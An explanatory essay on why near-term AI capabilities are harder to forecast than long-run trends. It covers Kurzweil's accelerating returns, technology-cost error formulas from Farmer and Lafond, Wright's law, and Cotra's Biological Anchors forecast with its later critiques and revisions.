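# Why near-term AI capabilities are hard to predict even when long-run growth looks clear

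## What is said to be predictable and what is not

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Most forecasters start from a capability curve, which plots some measure of what AI systems can do against time or the resources used to train them. They then extrapolate, which means fitting a pattern to the past values and continuing it.

Many forecasters think that machine intelligence improves at a steady and roughly foreseeable pace over years, but that nobody can say what next spring's models will do that this autumn's cannot. The usual explanation for why the long run would be easier to predict than the short runs within it is that the two predictions concern different quantities. Long-run predictions concern aggregate measures, which combine performance on many tasks into one number and tend to move smoothly. Short-run predictions concern specific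 capabilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, which one model may lack and the next may have. This explanation is partly right. The eight cases below, which range from the cost of technologies to a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, show where it holds and where it fails.

### Kurzweil's gas

The best-known image for the view comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil (2006) claimed that he could name the future cost of a unit of computing, or of reading one letter of DNA, and would probably be right, although he could not foresee the fate of any particular project. To explain how both could be true he turned to physics. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, but the overall properties of trillions of trillions of molecules follow the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. (Pressure is the textbook example, though he did not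 name it.)

Kurzweil's favourite evidence was the falling price of transistors. He reported that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002, with smooth growth in between despite wars, recessions and trade disputes (Kurzweil, 2007). That increase is about 23 doublings, or one roughly every year and a half. He plotted such data on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, appears as a straight line on that scale, which is why people who argue about AI progress talk so much about straight lines.

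Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. He described it at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, and returned to it in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he classed price, performance and capacity as predictable, but not which project, company or technical standard will win. The technology behind the trend also changes. In the 1950s, engineers reached the limit of how small they could make vacuum tubes, and transistors replaced them. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. On his account, the long-run exponential is a chain of these curves, each beginning as the previous one flattens.

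The analogy with a gas only partly holds for AI. Averages are smooth when individual deviations cancel. If *n* quantities vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of only σ/√*n*, which is close to zero for the molecules in a jar. AI laboratories are far from independent, because they buy the same chips and copy one another's methods. If every pair of laboratories has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average never falls below σ√ρ, however many laboratories there are. With ρ at a quarter, that is half the standard deviation of a single laboratory. A new training method that everyone adopts within a year can therefore change the overall trend. In addition, no law of physics fixes the growth rate of a technology. Kurzweil's theory is that the rate should hold because engineers use the latest tools to build the next ones, but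 the evidence that it does hold is historical.

Kurzweil graded 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and 12 more as "essentially correct". He used the second label for things that had not yet happened but that he thought were only a few years away, reasoning that he had made his forecasts by decade. That standard is defensible for judging whether he got the trend right, but lenient for judging whether he got the dates right.

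### The argument over straight lines

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI, argued online about whether it would arrive smoothly. Yudkowsky pointed out that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight trend lines for as long as there were lines to extend. Christiano expected the trends to continue until steady growth had transformed the world, while Yudkowsky expected life to go on roughly as usual until a sudden break. Yudkowsky added that a trend may continue or may break suddenly, and that somebody can always find a graph afterward on which the results form a straight line.

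Christiano replied by offering to bet on nearly anything. He reasoned that if his view of technology was better, it should also produce better forecasts of everyday events. He thought AI would develop like aircraft, solar panels or genome sequencing, where large jumps become rarer as more money and people enter the field.

Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's estimates, its program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than a 2012 program, a gain of sixteen years' progress at the old rate in about five years. Christiano, who defends smooth trends, discounted part of the gain because AlphaZero had better hardware and ratings from self-play run high, but he still put it around ten years ahead of schedule. He explained that very few people had been working on Go, so the first serious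 effort could make a lot of easy progress. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a forecaster has to know how many people are working in a field before trusting its trend.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one clear disagreement about the near future, which was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that this would happen by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. If that settles the question, the result is evidence for Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about four, but it is only one event. Christiano's caveat about his forecast is more relevant to predictability. He said at the time that he had not read his number off a trend line, because a trend cannot be extended that far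 from so early a point.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky later restated the distinction with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They separate the aspects of the future that knowledge and effort can reveal from those that are "impossibly hard calls". They think one fairly easy kind of call is to recognize that the laws of physics allow something and predict that someone will eventually build it. Their example, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is close to Kurzweil's. An ice cube is certain to melt, even though no one can predict the paths of its molecules.

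Yudkowsky and Soares consider the timing of dangerous AI hard to predict. "There are easy calls and hard calls," they write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's companion website, and they say they cannot tell exactly when it will arrive. They cite the precedent of Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw nuclear chain reactions. In his 1939 letter warning the United States, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

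Yudkowsky and Soares do regard one conditional prediction as easy. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Many people dispute this, and growth curves could not settle the disagreement. Apart from the physics, their forecast has little in common with Kurzweil's, since he predicts a growth rate, while they predict an outcome and decline to give a rate or a date.

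### Direction, growth rate and date

"The long run is clear" can therefore mean at least three things, and a forecaster may be right about one and wrong about another.

The claim that long-run growth looks clear can mean that AI systems will do more than they do now, or that they will one day match people at some kind of work. This is the weakest reading of the claim, and a forecaster can make it without giving any numbers.

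The claim that long-run growth is predictable can also be about the average growth rate. A measure's growth rate is how fast its logarithm rises, often expressed as a doubling time, the time the measure takes to double. The same ten-year average can result from steady growth or from eight flat years followed by two of rapid gains, so a correct forecast of that average may not help predict growth over the next year.

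Or the claim can be about a date, the day on which the measure reaches some level of interest. A date takes more information than a rate. If the measure now stands at *y*₀ and doubles every *T* years, it will reach the level *y*\* after

*t* = *T* × log₂(*y*\*/*y*₀) years.

Suppose the goal is 4,096 times the present level, which is twelve doublings away. Reaching it takes six years if the level doubles every six months, and nine years if it doubles every nine months. If the forecaster is also unsure about the goal, and it could be eight times higher, that adds three doublings, or another year and a half at the faster pace. Both errors can occur even if growth stays exponential.

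The larger problem is often that nobody knows how much progress a goal requires. In an interview, *The Singularity*, Kurzweil compared the growth of computing with an estimate of the calculating power of all human brains and predicted a crossover around 2030. He also bet $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by 2029. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* in IEEE Spectrum, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do it. They were questioning the step from an amount of computing to an ability, for which he had no comparable curve, rather than the hardware trend.

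Forecast dates have moved a good deal while the direction stayed the same. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, expected the first truly general AI in 2049. The If Anyone Builds It page records that their estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. The cases test direction, growth rate and date separately because a correct forecast of one is easy to mistake for a correct forecast of another.

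### Loss, benchmarks and the shape of a curve

For language models, the standard example of a predictable aggregate measure is loss: a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as they increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power (usually shortened to "compute"). A formula fitted to this regularity is a scaling law. In its simplest form it is a power law,

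*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line. With *b* at 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent again. The line cannot go on for ever, because text contains some randomness that no model can predict, and researchers find it hard to estimate in advance where that floor lies.

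Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the two-part view its modern form in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that loss is predictable and correlates loosely with performance across many tasks, but that specific capabilities cannot be foreseen. They compared this to weather, which is harder to predict for a day than for a season. This is partly because any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does. If a model goes from failing to mastering one of a thousand tasks, its average score across them rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Many such jumps at different model sizes can add up to a smooth curve. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, acquired three-digit addition in roughly this abrupt way.

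Ganguli and colleagues said they did not know when or why such jumps occur. They also described a kind of surprise unrelated to scaling curves. A model accepts any text as input, so a capability can go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody tries it, and a forecast can fail because nobody was measuring that capability. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that with the right prompts it would discuss any topic.

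To measure specific capabilities, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score, usually between 0 and 100 percent. Since no model can score below the bottom or above the top, a benchmark curve often comes out roughly S-shaped whatever the underlying progress looks like. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic one,

*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

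with *K* the ceiling, *r* the initial growth rate and *t*₀ the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Well before *t*₀ the formula is almost identical to an exponential. When the matching exponential would have reached a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9 percent below it, a gap that ordinary noise in the data easily covers. At the inflection point the exponential would already have reached the ceiling, and the S-curve is halfway there.

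### Where extrapolation may fail

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, defends extrapolation for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence, but distrusts it for tasks they cannot do or do very badly. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table does not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, so extending its entries would not have predicted the AI systems of 2025.

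A low score can still be part of a measurable trend, though. Fortune relates Kurzweil's example of the human genome project, which had finished 1 percent of its work after seven years and was on schedule. At a constant pace, the rest would have taken almost seven more centuries, but the output was doubling every year, and 1 percent is seven doublings short of the whole. But when every model scores zero on a task, there is no growth rate to measure, and a logarithmic scale does not help, because zero has no logarithm.

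There are six regions in which a forecaster has reason to distrust the line:

- Near zero, the scores contain too little information to show whether progress is under way or how fast it is.
- At a threshold, a small gain in the underlying skill turns failure on a task into success, so the score leaps while the aggregate measure barely moves.
- At a change of method, the old data describe a way of building AI systems that developers have stopped relying on.
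- Near an inflection point, an exponential and an S-curve fit the past about equally well and then part company.
- Near the top of a test, scores flatten because few points remain to win, even if the systems keep improving.
- Where AI progress starts to speed up further AI progress, the growth rate itself rises, and a line fitted to earlier years will run too low.

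## Technology costs: how forecast error grows with time

Even a trend whose underlying rate never changes is noisy, so a forecast that extends it will have some error, usually more the further ahead it reaches. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how fast that error should grow and checked their prediction against old cost records. They chose costs because the data exist and because costs are easier to compare across technologies than most other measures of progress.

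They began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database that includes transistors, hard drives, DNA sequencing, solar panels, milk, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. Its compilers took whatever cost series they could find in the literature, and many cover only 15 or 20 years. The chemical series all stop at about the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

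Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. The other 53 improved at very different rates. Transistor prices fell by about 39 percent a year, and the cost of primary aluminium by about 2 percent. Dropping the 13 probably makes the results look somewhat better than they should, because the choice was based on each technology's whole record, including the years later used to test the forecasts. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which declines would last.

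### A random walk with drift

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for the rule that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond added noise to that rule. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + *n*.

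Here *μ* is the drift, the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. This model is a random walk with drift. A *K* of 0.2 means a typical year's change differs from the average by about 20 percent.

In this model, shocks last. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price, and the price is not expected to return to the old trend line. Forecasters had more commonly fitted one straight line through all the points and treated every deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

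To forecast *t* years ahead, the forecaster takes today's log cost and adds *t* times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. Only the first and last costs in those *m* years affect that average, since everything in between cancels out. If the true drift is constant and the shocks are independent, the error in the forecast log cost has a variance of

*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The first term, *K*²*t*, comes from future shocks, so more past data cannot reduce it. There will be *t* of these shocks, each with variance *K*², and because they are independent, their variances add up.

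The second term, *K*²*t*²/*m*, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast applies the same estimate every year, so after *t* years the error is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. The two terms are equal when *t* = *m*, where the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back, and the second is larger for any longer forecast.

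### Forecasting from the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates using only data available at the time. For a series running from 1960 to 1980, for example, they would use the costs from 1960 to 1965 to estimate the average yearly change and the noise, then forecast the cost in 1966 and every later year. Then they would move forward a year and repeat the process with 1961 to 1966. Six years of data give only five yearly changes (*m* = 5), which is very little, but the short window allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead.

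A 20 percent forecast error is large for milk but small for computer memory, so Farmer and Lafond made errors comparable by dividing each one by the technology's estimated noise. They also ran the same forecasts on many simulated datasets of the same size and shape to see how much scatter to expect from chance.

The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so consecutive shocks reinforce each other instead of cancelling. With an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63 (zero would mean independent shocks), the predicted errors closely matched the real ones at nearly every forecast horizon.

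Farmer and Lafond chose the parameter value of 0.63 to produce that match, which weakens it as evidence. When they estimated the parameter directly from the cost series, they got about 0.25, and statistical tests rejected that value. Still, a single value fit twenty forecast distances at once, which they rightly point out was not guaranteed. The test therefore supports the shape of the error curve more strongly than the explanation for its height.

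Two other results bear on whether the drift is constant. Forecasts improved as the window grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, roughly as they should if old data remain relevant. But in forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, costs fell somewhat more slowly than predicted. Several of the series contain clear breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts across these breaks, so their measured errors include the errors the breaks caused.

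### A measure that doubles every year

The same formula applies to rising measures. For example, a measure that doubles every year has a drift of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose the yearly noise is 0.2 and the forecaster has sixteen past changes to work from.

One year ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (1 + 1/16), or 0.0425, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.21. Sixteen years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (16 + 16), or 1.28, and the standard deviation is 1.13. These are errors in the logarithm of the level. Raising e to the power of the error converts it to a ratio. Dividing the error by *t* gives the error in the average growth rate, and dividing it by the drift gives the error in the date at which the measure crosses a threshold.

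| Forecast distance | Error in average yearly growth rate | Error in level | Error in crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.21 | 23 percent | 0.3 years |
| 4 years | 0.11 | a factor of 1.6 | 0.6 years |
| 16 years | 0.07 | a factor of 3.1 | 1.6 years |

Over longer periods, the average growth rate becomes easier to predict, but the level at a given date and the date of reaching a given level become harder. Over one year, the plausible doubling times run from about 9 months to 17. Over sixteen years they run only from 11 months to a little over 13, because good and bad years partly cancel. But the level depends on the sum of all the yearly shocks, which becomes more uncertain as years are added. The central forecast for sixteen years is growth by a factor of about 65,000, and the range within one standard deviation is 21,000 to 200,000. An error of a tenth in the growth rate can therefore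 put the level off by a factor of three.

Kurzweil's claim that the long run is easier to predict is therefore correct for the average growth rate. The error in that rate is *K* × √(1/*t* + 1/*m*), which shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead but never falls below *K*/√*m*, or 0.05 in this example.

Errors in most real cases are also larger than in this example. Allowing for autocorrelation of 0.63 barely changes the one-year figures, but it raises the sixteen-year error to a factor of about 4.6 in the level and 2.2 years in the date. A *K* of 0.2 is also low for something that improves so fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are noisier, with *K* averaging about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, or about 0.54 for a measure that doubles every year. Transistors were less noisy than this rule suggests, while DNA sequencing was noisier. With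 *K* at 0.54 and no autocorrelation, the sixteen-year error is a factor of about 20 in the level and more than four years in the date.

If noise rises almost in proportion to the speed of progress, fast progress makes dates only slightly easier to predict. A given error in the level corresponds to fewer months when progress is fast, but the errors in the level also tend to be larger.

### Time or production

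The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of the cost of making aeroplanes. It holds that cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Forecasting with Wright's law requires a forecast of production, while Moore's law predicts cost from time alone. But Wright's law allows for the possibility that making more of something makes it cheaper.

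The two laws are hard to tell apart. Under Wright's law, log cost changes by a constant *ω* for each unit increase in log cumulative production. If log cumulative production rises by *r* each year, log cost changes by *ω* × *r* each year, which is Moore's law. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated *ω* at −0.38, a 23 percent fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, and *r* at 0.318. The product is −0.121, which matches the average yearly change in log cost that they measured directly.

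Lafond and colleagues ran the hindcasting test on 51 technologies and gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by supplying it with the true later production figures. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one rule missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction. They also warned that the causation may run from price to production, because a lower price increases demand.

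Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law. The Wright's law forecast is higher because the growth of solar power has to slow before solar supplies all the world's energy.

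AI forecasters face a similar choice between plotting capability against time and plotting it against training compute. As long as compute grows at a steady exponential rate, both curves will fit past data about equally well. If that growth slows, the forecasts will diverge, and their fit to past data will not show which one to believe.

### Later tests on energy costs

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues applied the noisy version of Wright's law to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 percent intervals. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, but that record is short and volatile, and the method had produced suitably wide intervals. As in the earlier test of Wright's law, the forecasts used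 actual later deployment figures, so they show how well the method predicts cost when deployment is already known.

Projections from energy modellers did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 of them, from nine teams, for how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a fall of about a quarter, while the actual fall was about four fifths. The modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, but governments used them to plan. Many of the models also set minimum costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

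Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast that can now be checked. They expected the price of solar modules to keep falling by about 10 percent a year from 82 cents per watt in 2013, with a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their method implies a central estimate of about 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical module cost for that year of $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents per watt. (They use 2020 dollars and Farmer and Lafond used 2013 dollars, which matters little here.) The estimate was close, but the range within one standard deviation ran from about 15 to 62 cents, so a much larger error would also have been consistent with the model. The method predicts dates very poorly in this case because the drift is small compared with the noise. A price that the central forecast reaches in 2030 could easily arrive ten years late.

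Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that the statistical rules came closer to actual 2019 costs than panels of experts did, and that the experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030. Every method still underestimated progress in almost all of the six energy technologies compared. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy, social pressure and market forces had changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the errors had a common cause and would not have averaged out across technologies.

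### When the drift changes

The error formula assumes that shocks can permanently raise or lower the level but never change the drift, which is the average yearly change.

Wind power shows how that assumption can fail without any dramatic event. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of a wind farm into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980. The other costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data, perhaps because bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to put up. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually approach a floor of about $35. They see no floor for solar power, because both parts of its cost have fallen by about 12 percent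 a year.

Farmer also worked with Way on the 2022 paper, which said there was no empirical evidence for cost floors. The new floor has a better basis than the old ones because it comes from a measured component rather than a modeller's guess. It is still an extrapolation, and a cheaper way of installing turbines would make it wrong.

The formula also treats the choice of model as fixed, so *K* and *m* don't reflect disagreement between models. *The structure of technological learning*, a paper on the cost of water electrolysis, compares several reasonable ways of applying Wright's law, which differ in whether experience in one region or with one design lowers costs for others. They give materially different forecasts even when the assumed learning rate is the same.

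Suppose the measure in the earlier example switches permanently from doubling every twelve months to doubling every nine, so that the drift rises from 0.69 to 0.92. After one year, the level is 26 percent above the old forecast, only slightly more than the 23 percent that ordinary noise would produce. After sixteen years, it is 40 times the old forecast, and the average growth rate, which the formula put within 0.07, is off by 0.23. The growth rate is therefore the easiest quantity to forecast over long periods only if the drift stays the same.

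A forecaster would also be slow to notice the change. With *K* at 0.2 and sixteen years of earlier data, the difference in average growth takes about four years at the new pace to exceed two standard deviations. By then the level is 2.5 times what the old trend predicted. Measuring every month would not reveal the change sooner, because in a random walk the estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last values and the time between them.

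## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra combined several smooth trends in computing to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that causes a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Such a change would probably take systems about as capable as people. Her report, Biological Anchors, put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. When she posted the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that it might contain errors and asked readers not to spread its main graphs on social media.

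### From a brain to a date

Cotra measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. She first asked how many it would take to train a transformative model using 2020 methods.

For her main estimates she assumed that such a model would do roughly as much computation per second as a human brain. Training it would then take

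*C* = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α* FLOP.

Here *P* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model of that size needs *K* × *P*^*α* training examples, where *K* and *α* describe how existing models scale. *H* is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in one example, and *F* is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience. If each example has to last a year rather than a second, training takes about 30 million (10^7.5) times as much compute.

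According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Cotra used six biological comparisons. Three came from the formula, with short, medium and long horizons. The other three started from the information in the human genome, the computation a brain does while a child grows up, and the computation animal brains did over all of evolution. Epoch AI reports that she spread 90 percent of her weight across the comparisons and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

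Next she projected how much compute a developer could afford. She expected spending on training to grow, the price of a FLOP to fall, and better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the requirement.

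The time until then is the gap divided by the yearly growth, as with doublings, but here both are measured in powers of ten. A gap of 12 powers of ten closes in 30 years if effective compute grows by 0.4 powers a year, or 2.5 times. It closes in 15 years at 0.8 powers a year and in 60 years at 0.2. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate by a factor of two in either direction therefore has a 45-year range of possible dates, even though effective compute follows a smooth exponential in every case.

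### The trend that was too slow

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander found that most of the forecast's premises had held up. Cotra had expected AI to keep improving as developers trained it with more compute, and it did. She was also close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. As a rough check on physical compute, the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. That is three orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 in under five years, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, not counting better algorithms.

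Cotra's large mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, but they improved by 200 percent, becoming 3.0 times as efficient each year. Physical compute for the largest training runs was growing 3.6 times a year, so effective compute was growing almost elevenfold. Alexander took the measured rates from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data in a 2025 report card on a later version of the model. Cotra had also left out a smaller factor, the growing length of training runs.

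Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year.

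She then lowered that rate. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test, whereas progress towards a transformative model would have to be indirect because nobody had yet trained one. Alexander explains that this adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the savings there, while many remained to be found at the frontier.

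Even the unadjusted 68 percent would have been much too low. On a logarithmic scale, it is only about a third of the way from 30 percent to 200 percent. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, a reader suspected that social pressure had settled the date before the modelling began. Alexander answered that Cotra had relied on the only study of its kind available to her and so had little freedom to choose the number. The reader replied that she later shortened her forecast by changing several other parts of the model, which suggests that she had more freedom than Alexander claimed.

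The error is about as large as in the 12-power example. In the version of the model that Crox reviewed, effective compute originally grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.4 powers of ten. If algorithmic progress is 200 percent a year instead of 30 percent, that factor rises to 5.8, or 0.76 powers of ten, and the crossing comes after 16 years instead of 30. If the model also uses the measured growth in physical compute, the crossing comes in less than 12 years.

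The random-walk formula for technology costs would not have revealed this mistake, because it accounts for noise in the data used to estimate a growth rate, and Cotra's error was to use good data on the wrong task.

### How the median moved

Tom Davidson built the model that Crox reviewed, extending Cotra's method in 2023 to let AI systems speed up AI research. Alexander gives the medians for both models, though in his later review he puts Cotra's first median at 2053.

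| Forecast | Central date | What it dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | Transformative AI |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | Transformative AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | Human-level AI |
| Crox, 2025 | About 2030 | AI able to automate the whole economy |

Cotra revised her own forecast by twelve years before most of the evidence on growth rates came in. She attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation, and less to events in the world, so the forecast leaves the date fairly uncertain.

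Davidson's change moved the median about ten years earlier. His model also forecasts that it will take about three years to get from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander did not think that this feedback explained Cotra's error, because in February 2026 it had barely begun to have effects. By November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

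Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, starting from a run that reached full automation in 2040. He updated the growth rates, using conservative assumptions, which moved the date to late 2034. He also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, which implied that full automation required about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP rather than 10³⁶. This second change by itself moved the date to 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow as training runs became too expensive, considered faster and slower scenarios, and arrived at an average of about 2030.

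Changing the estimate of how much compute is needed moved the date by eight years, while changing the growth rates moved it by less than six. The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 2.5 percent is a judgement, and Crox thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was reasonable.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky (2021) thought that the method could not work, however careful the estimates. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, so he was almost exactly right about the hardware trend, but strong AI did not follow.

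Yudkowsky argues that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the second is much harder to graph, and he thinks people know almost nothing about the third. He compares forecasting from the brain's computing power to predicting that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts. Nobody would take that prediction seriously, because computers use energy so differently from brains, and he sees no reason to expect them to use computation more similarly.

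He also tested the model against the past. If the compute needed for a result halves every two or three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods should therefore have been able to reproduce any 2021 AI system with 50 times the compute it used, which he found absurd. Because knowledge accumulates, he expected unknown improvements to bring AI sooner than Cotra's median.

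(He added a jibe, Platt's law, which holds that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. The evidence for it is loose. Alexander's 2022 review notes that Moravec's forecast and one of Kurzweil's were both 22 years out.)

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's argument did not require developers to follow the route whose cost she had estimated. She thought her estimate could still give a useful median if transformative AI came by a very different path. As Alexander describes her reasoning, the cost of one huge training run is in some ways an upper bound, since a cheaper route may turn up first, and in other ways a lower bound. She compromised by treating it as a central estimate. This is a fair answer to the charge that she had assumed today's methods would last, but it gives no strong reason for the median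 to fall where she put it.

Other defenders argued that compute deserved its central place. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that compute had grown by many powers of ten while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Christiano had some evidence from chess that hardware mattered more than algorithms. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But algorithms looked far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old ones basically could not scale up that far. That fits the later finding about AlexNet. The value of better algorithms depends on the level of performance a forecaster has in mind, and nobody has been able to measure that value for AI that matches people.

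Later evidence settles some of this argument. Measured growth in compute supports Cotra and her defenders on what would drive progress, but measured efficiency gains support Yudkowsky's suspicion that her algorithmic parameter was weak and her date too late. His prediction that a different method would intervene is harder to judge. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* gives the example of reasoning models, which improve by computing for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. One commenter objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it does little to change the overall relationship between compute and ability.

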